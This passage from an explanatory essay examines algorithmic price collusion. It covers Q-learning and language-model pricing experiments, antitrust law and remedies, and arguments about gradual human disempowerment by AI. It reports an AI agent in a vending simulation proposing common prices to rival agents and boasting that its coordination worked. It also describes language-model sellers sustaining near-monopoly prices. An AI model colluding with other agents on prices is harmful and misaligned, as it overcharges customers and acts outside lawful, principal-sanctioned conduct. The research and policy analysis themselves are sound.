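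After a small forced price cut, both programs lowered their prices further before prices recovered. Calvano and colleagues argue that this makes sense as a punishment but would be hard to explain if the market were a stable system returning mechanically to its resting point. The argument isn't decisive, because a stable system can also keep moving away from its resting point after the initial push ends. Two variations provide better evidence. Programs with no memory of past prices, which couldn't punish anyone, priced almost competitively. So did programs that put little weight on future profits, for which a later punishment hardly mattered.

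### Why punishing a rival can pay

Suppose only two merchants sell grain in a town. Each earns 100 coins a day if both charge the competitive price, and 150 if both charge a higher price. A merchant who undercuts the other earns 220 that day. Both value a coin tomorrow at 0.95 of a coin today.

Each merchant follows the same rule. He charges the high price, but if either of them undercuts, he charges the competitive price for the next two days and then returns to the high price. Undercutting gains a merchant 70 coins today but loses him 50 on each of the next two days. Those losses are worth 47.5 and 45.1 coins today, so he ends up about 23 coins worse off. He also can't gain by changing his price during the two days of punishment, because the competitive price is his best response to a rival who charges it. If each merchant expects the other to follow the rule, neither gains by breaking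 it, so the rule is an equilibrium.

Economists call this a *repeated game*, one in which the same players meet again and again and can respond to what happened before. Under a harsher rule that never forgives, the merchants can sustain the high price if

150 ≥ 220(1 − *d*) + 100*d*

where *d* is the value today of a coin tomorrow. This holds whenever *d* is at least 0.58. Many other prices can be equilibria too, and the theory doesn't predict which one the merchants will reach.

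A merchant who punishes his rival for cutting prices is protecting his own revenue. To an outsider he seems to be defending a common cause, and the two merchants would charge the same prices if they had agreed to punish price cuts. Defending a high price is therefore a kind of persistence, and it is no better evidence of a shared goal than the persistence discussed earlier.

About half of Calvano and colleagues' sessions ended in an exact equilibrium, in which each program's choices were the best possible reply to the other's, and most of the rest came close. The experimenters also ran sessions in which one firm's costs were a quarter of the other's. A single owner would have shifted sales to the lower-cost firm, but the programs divided the extra profit in favour of the less efficient firm, and their joint gain fell from 85 per cent to 71 per cent. This counts against joint profit as their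 collective goal, but it doesn't rule out every kind of agreement, since human cartels also struggle to divide sales efficiently when their members can't pay one another.

### Language models as sellers

Few firms would wait through a million periods of trial and error. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) avoided this delay by running two copies of GPT-4 in the same market for only 300 periods. Each copy saw prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 periods, and wrote plans to use later. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention cooperating with the other seller.

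Fish and colleagues tried two sets of instructions, and prices rose above the competitive level under both. One set repeated that profit came first, while the other pointed out that pricing below the competitor usually increases sales. Prices were higher under the first set, with profits close to those of a monopoly. When the researchers repeated that version in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model, the average price was 1.79.

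The plans give some idea of why. Of 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, the researchers returned to an earlier point in a session, replaced a model's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars and let it choose again. Prices rose by 0.039 on average, while a sentence about undercutting lowered them by 0.038. Like the altered blueprint, the planted sentences changed what followed, but they described a danger to the seller's own profits and did not mention a price the two sellers should reach together.

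Fish and colleagues also found that the models responded to each other's prices, and interpreted this as reward and punishment. But the response was weak. Under the instructions that produced the higher prices, a lasting cut of 0.10 by one seller would lower the other's price by only about 0.02. If sellers expected no stronger response, their best prices in this market would settle near 1.56, far below the monopoly price. The average could hide a few severe price wars, or the models may have been avoiding a punishment that seldom came. In another test, telling the models that earlier profits were preferable to later ones barely changed prices, although a seller who cares less about the future should be more tempted to undercut.

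Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* that sellers' time horizons affected prices. The sellers ran on DeepSeek-R1, an open model, with instructions to be patient or to care only about immediate profit. In markets with two short-sighted sellers, prices were competitive. The table shows how far prices rose above that level in other markets.

| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
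|---|---|
| Two patient models | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with less data on rivals' past prices | 7% |
| One larger model, one smaller | 21% |
| Three patient models | 36% |
| Four patient models | 11% |
| Five patient models | 3% |

Differences in patience or data reduced the high prices, but a difference in model size did not, because the smaller model followed the larger one. These results suggest that experiments with two identical sellers overstate the danger of high prices in markets where firms use different software.

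Prices also depend on how a firm sets up its model. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, had models sell identical goods, so the cheaper seller took every customer. Models that received the full history of both sellers' prices and chose a new price each period kept prices high. Models that received only summaries and chose a mix of prices to use for the next 25 periods moved towards the competitive price. When one of each kind competed, the model with the full history sometimes set a very high price and the other repeatedly undercut it, so prices never settled but stayed above cost.

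Unlike these sellers, those in a simulated vending business run by the company Andon Labs could talk to each other. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common price levels to its rivals and later noted that "my pricing coordination worked". The paper warns that it may be impossible to tell tacit from explicit collusion among AI agents. Here it was fairly easy because the model named the price and asked the others to join in, but an observer who saw only the prices could not have told this case from those in which the sellers could not communicate.

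### High prices without threats

Many economists reserve the word *collusion* for high prices sustained by reward and punishment. But high prices can also arise between sellers who never threaten each other. Bichler and colleagues tested a standard learning method called UCB, which scores each price by its average profit so far, plus a bonus if it has seldom been tried, and picks the price with the highest score. The program learns only from its own profits. Two copies nevertheless ended up charging prices 93 per cent of the way from cost to the highest price allowed.

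*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier work that probably explains why some pricing programs keep prices high. Two identical programs that make no random choices try the same prices at the same time, so neither tests what it would gain by undercutting the other. The resulting prices are an attractor of the learning process but not an equilibrium between the firms, since either firm could make much more money by changing its price alone.

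Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, call such apparent collusion *spurious*. It arises even in markets where real collusion is impossible by design. *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of programs that operate batteries, attributes seemingly collusive behaviour to too little experimentation rather than the excessive sophistication others had suspected. The Decoder reports that trading programs in simulated financial markets made high profits both through cartel-like tactics and through what the researchers called "artificial stupidity".

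If high prices come from poor learning, better programs might remove them. In simulations, Lambin, Abada and Tchakarov's *Collusion by mistake* found that some more sophisticated programs exploit the seemingly collusive ones. *Artificial Collusion* adds that Q-learning takes so long to find collusive equilibria that they are irrelevant to a firm's objective. This is a strong objection to drawing conclusions about real shops from the 2020 experiment. It has less force against language models, which reached high prices within 300 periods and have continued to do so as they have become more capable.

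High prices can also arise without threats or mistakes. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues consider a seller who uses a program with *no regret*, meaning that in the long run no fixed price would have earned the seller noticeably more. A second seller then chooses a strategy against that program. Suppose the goods cost nothing to make and the one customer each day will pay up to 100 coins.

1. The second seller charges 40 coins on six days out of ten and 100 on the other four, at random, whatever its rival does.
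2. The learning program could charge 39 and always make the sale, earning 39 coins a day. It does slightly better by charging 99 and selling only on the days when its rival charges 100, which earns it 39.6. So it learns to charge 99.
3. The second seller sells on the other six days and earns 24 coins a day on average. The customer pays about 64.

The second seller could undercut 99 for a while, but the program would then lower its price too. Neither seller threatens the other, since one ignores its rival and the other just learns which prices are profitable. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that high prices arise this way against any no-regret program, as long as the second seller earns at least what it would by pricing at random.

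*Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that Q-learning programs can also lock in high prices permanently without any punishment. The model in *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (Cho and Williams, 2024) rules out every channel for collusion but repeatedly produces collusive prices. An investigator who finds no punishments in a program therefore can't conclude that its prices are competitive.

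### How US law draws the line

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, so a plaintiff has to show an agreement. A court can infer one from circumstantial evidence, so Arunachaleswaran and colleagues slightly overstate the requirement when they say that courts require overt communication. But parallel pricing alone doesn't prove an agreement, even when each seller knows the others will follow its prices.

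In *Matsushita v. Zenith* (1986), American television makers accused Japanese rivals of conspiring for years to sell at a loss. The Supreme Court held that a plaintiff who relies on ambiguous evidence must offer something that "tends to exclude the possibility" that the defendants acted independently. *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) concerned regional telephone companies that had stayed out of one another's territories. The Court said that a complaint describing parallel conduct must also allege enough facts to suggest an agreement. Otherwise, the case ends before the plaintiff can demand the companies' documents.

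Courts therefore compare an agreement with independent self-interest, including the interest of a seller who expects rivals to respond, and not with chance.

*Plus factors* are additional facts that can make independent action unlikely. Courts have no fixed list, but the common ones correspond fairly closely to proposed signs of a goal.

| Plus factor | Related criterion | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
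| Sellers had a motive to conspire | Somebody benefits | Sellers gain from high prices with or without an agreement |
| Sellers punished those who undercut | Persistence | Punishment can be an equilibrium |
| Conduct changed suddenly with no change in costs or demand | Response to changed consequences | One seller may lead and the rest follow |
| A seller acted against its own interest unless others did the same | Restoring an outcome without private gain | The act may pay in the long run |
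| Sellers exchanged messages or private plans | Representing the outcome | Knowing a rival's plans isn't yet agreeing to them |

Acting against self-interest should be the strongest evidence of agreement that a court can find in a firm's conduct, but it is weaker evidence in repeated games. A merchant who refuses to undercut gives up 70 coins today, but the refusal is not a sacrifice once the court counts the next two days. Such conduct is persuasive evidence only if it would lose money even after rivals' likely responses.

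Messages are usually the strongest evidence of an agreement, but even they need interpretation. In a 2015 case about the price of text messages, an executive at one phone company had called a price rise "colusive" in an email. Judge Richard Posner still ruled for the companies, because the evidence was at least as consistent with firms watching and following one another as with an agreement.

The lawyer Donald Turner gave a practical reason for this line in 1962. A court that ordered sellers to ignore their rivals' reactions would be ordering them to behave irrationally, and nobody could tell whether they had obeyed. This argument is weaker for pricing programs, because a programmer can remove rivals' prices from a program's inputs and, as Calvano and colleagues pointed out in 2020, an authority can demand the program and test it in a simulation of the market. But the two copies of UCB show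 that sellers could fully obey an order to ignore rivals without prices coming down.

### Pricing software in the courts

*Learning to Charge More* notes that the US cases so far fit the "agreement paradigm", in which people share data or adopt a common adviser. These cases have not involved programs that learned high prices on their own.

The best-known case concerns RealPage, whose software recommends rents. In August 2024 the Justice Department and several states sued the company, alleging that competing landlords supplied confidential lease data and that the software used the pooled data to push rents up. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage would stop using rivals' confidential data to recommend current rents, and would train its models on that data only once it was at least a year old. It would also change features that discouraged landlords from lowering rents. Landlords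 separately agreed to pay tenants more than $140 million to settle a class action.

Keppo and colleagues regard their results on data access as experimental support for the theory behind the case, but the support is partial. Their sellers' high prices fell somewhat when one seller had less data than the other, whereas the settlement takes data away from everyone. The sellers also used data on past prices, not confidential leases.

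Using the same pricing software as a competitor is not by itself an agreement. In August 2025 a federal appeals court rejected a suit against Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same program. The software didn't pool the hotels' confidential data, and each hotel remained free to ignore its price recommendations.

Some states have gone further than federal law. Since December 2025, New York has forbidden landlords to knowingly or recklessly set rents on the advice of software that coordinates among several owners. A California law in force since January 2026 covers shared pricing algorithms in every industry. It forbids using one as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or coercing another business into adopting the algorithm's recommended price. It also allows complaints under the state's competition law to omit facts that tend to exclude independent action. This makes it easier to start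 a case, but a plaintiff still has to prove an agreement to win.

Firms can't count on blaming the software. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a Justice Department official, who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." That warning is easier to apply to a firm that knew what its program was doing than to one that gave a language model an innocent instruction and never looked at its plans.

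European Union law forbids agreements and also *concerted practices*, in which firms knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation, even if they never settle on a plan. In the *Eturas* case, decided in 2016, the operator of a Lithuanian travel-booking system had sent agencies a message announcing a cap on online discounts, then built the cap into the system. The EU's Court of Justice held that agencies which knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part in a concerted practice unless they distanced themselves from it, for example by objecting or reporting it.

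Yet European law also allows a firm to adapt intelligently to its rivals' conduct. In *Wood Pulp* (1993), the court said that parallel conduct proves a concerted practice only if no other explanation is plausible. So if two programs reach a high price without any contact between their owners, the owners would probably escape this rule too. European and American authorities can still block a merger that would make such pricing easier, because in merger control they assess the likely equilibrium and don't need to find an agreement.

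### Remedies for agreements and for equilibria

If the two grain merchants agreed on their rule at the inn, an authority can forbid the meetings, fine the merchants and offer leniency to whichever confesses first. Without the meetings, they may not be able to settle on a price or restore it after a misunderstanding. But if each merchant worked out the rule by watching the other's stall, the authority has no meetings to forbid and no agreement for them to confess to, so it has to make undercutting profitable instead.

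Suppose it delays the publication of prices, so that a merchant learns of an undercut a day later. The undercutter gains 70 coins on each of two days, worth 136.5 today, and the two days of punishment that follow cost him 88, so undercutting pays and the old rule is no longer an equilibrium. But the merchants could restore the equilibrium by punishing for four days, and the delay would also make it harder for customers to compare prices.

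Other proposals address the number of sellers, their software or the way customers find them. Keppo and colleagues suggest that merger reviews should consider whether a deal would give competing programs the same objectives, as well as the same code. They also mention research on platforms that increase the reward for undercutting by showing customers the cheaper sellers first. *Artificial Intelligence* proposes that a regulator step in while programs are still learning.

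Another approach is to test each program's record for *swap regret*. A seller has swap regret if it would have earned more by consistently replacing one of its prices with another, for example by charging 90 every time it charged 100. If two sellers both have no swap regret in the long run, their prices must become competitive on average. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that if only one seller passes the test, the other can choose a strategy that keeps both prices high, so a rule based on this test has to cover every seller in the market.

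*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) looks for AI counterparts to the measures people use against cartels. That search should distinguish agreements from equilibria. Leniency could work on the vending agents, since one might report another's proposal, but it would have no effect on two copies of UCB, which have no proposal to report.

Customers pay the same whether high prices come from an equilibrium or an agreement. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites researchers who make this point and conclude that the harm comes from the high prices themselves, whatever produces them. That is a good reason to measure prices first, but an authority still needs to know the cause to choose a remedy. A ban on messages doesn't change an equilibrium, and a new publication rule may give a cartel one more thing to coordinate on.

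### Harm that nobody pursues

The AI researcher Andrew Critch made a broader version of this argument in 2021. He used the term *robust agent-agnostic process* for a process that continues no matter which agents carry it out. If one firm refuses to automate its management, for example, faster rivals take its place and automation goes on. In Critch's main scenario, automated companies trade more and more with one another, too quickly for people to follow, until they use up resources that people need to live, without any machine having to plan this.

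Calvano and colleagues gave their trained pricing programs new partners. The profit gain from their high prices fell from 85 per cent to about 20 because each pair had learned its own way of coordinating. It then recovered almost to its old level in less than a tenth of the original training time.

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, objected that Critch's outcome seems to depend on machines that fail their owners. People with capable and loyal AI advisers would see the danger coming and could use those advisers to negotiate a way out. The objection is serious, but good advice isn't always enough. Every driver on the Braess network could know that the link adds 15 minutes to everyone's trip, but the first to stop using it would still lose time. The advisers would have to arrange a binding agreement. Competition law forbids this kind of coordination among sellers, but here society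 would need to encourage it.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, extends the concern from markets to governments and culture. These institutions serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and create. If AI does those things more cheaply, each firm or ministry has a reason to rely on people less, and ordinary people lose the influence that their usefulness gave them. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that this could happen without any AI seizing power. Suppose the new mill that raised the price of grain from 20 coins to 30 makes fuel for machines. A family that can pay only 25 now goes without grain, although nobody intended to harm them.

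Critics reply that people could still own the machines and vote, and so could tax the new wealth and share it. If the family received 5 more coins this way, it could buy the sack. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that such rights would last once institutions no longer depended on the people who held them. They point to states that live on oil revenue and are less responsive to their citizens. The comparison is suggestive, but some oil-rich countries have remained democratic, so the outcome seems to depend heavily on which institutions exist before the money arrives.

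*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) proposes designing markets for AI agents before they emerge unplanned. It suggests auctions to allocate resources fairly, "mission economies" that reward work on public goals, and partial barriers between the agents' markets and the human economy. The barriers are meant to contain events like the 2010 flash crash, when automated trading is thought to have set off a sudden collapse in share prices. The paper also predicts that people with better AI agents will get better deals, an advantage that good trading rules might limit but wouldn't remove.

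A designer also needs to know a great deal. *Agentic Hives* (Garnier, 2026) models a population of AI agents that grows and shrinks under a central coordinator. It proves that the model's equilibria are the best possible outcomes if the coordinator has full information and groups of agents affect one another only weakly. Under other assumptions, the model has several equilibria, or it cycles without settling, like the prices in Scarf's example.

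Even a perfect design would have to be adopted. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that no single actor controls how far the agents' markets are sealed off, since that depends on everyone who trades in them. A firm that connects its agents directly to the human economy may take customers from a firm that keeps its agents behind a barrier, so the barrier could fail for the same reason that drivers take the link.
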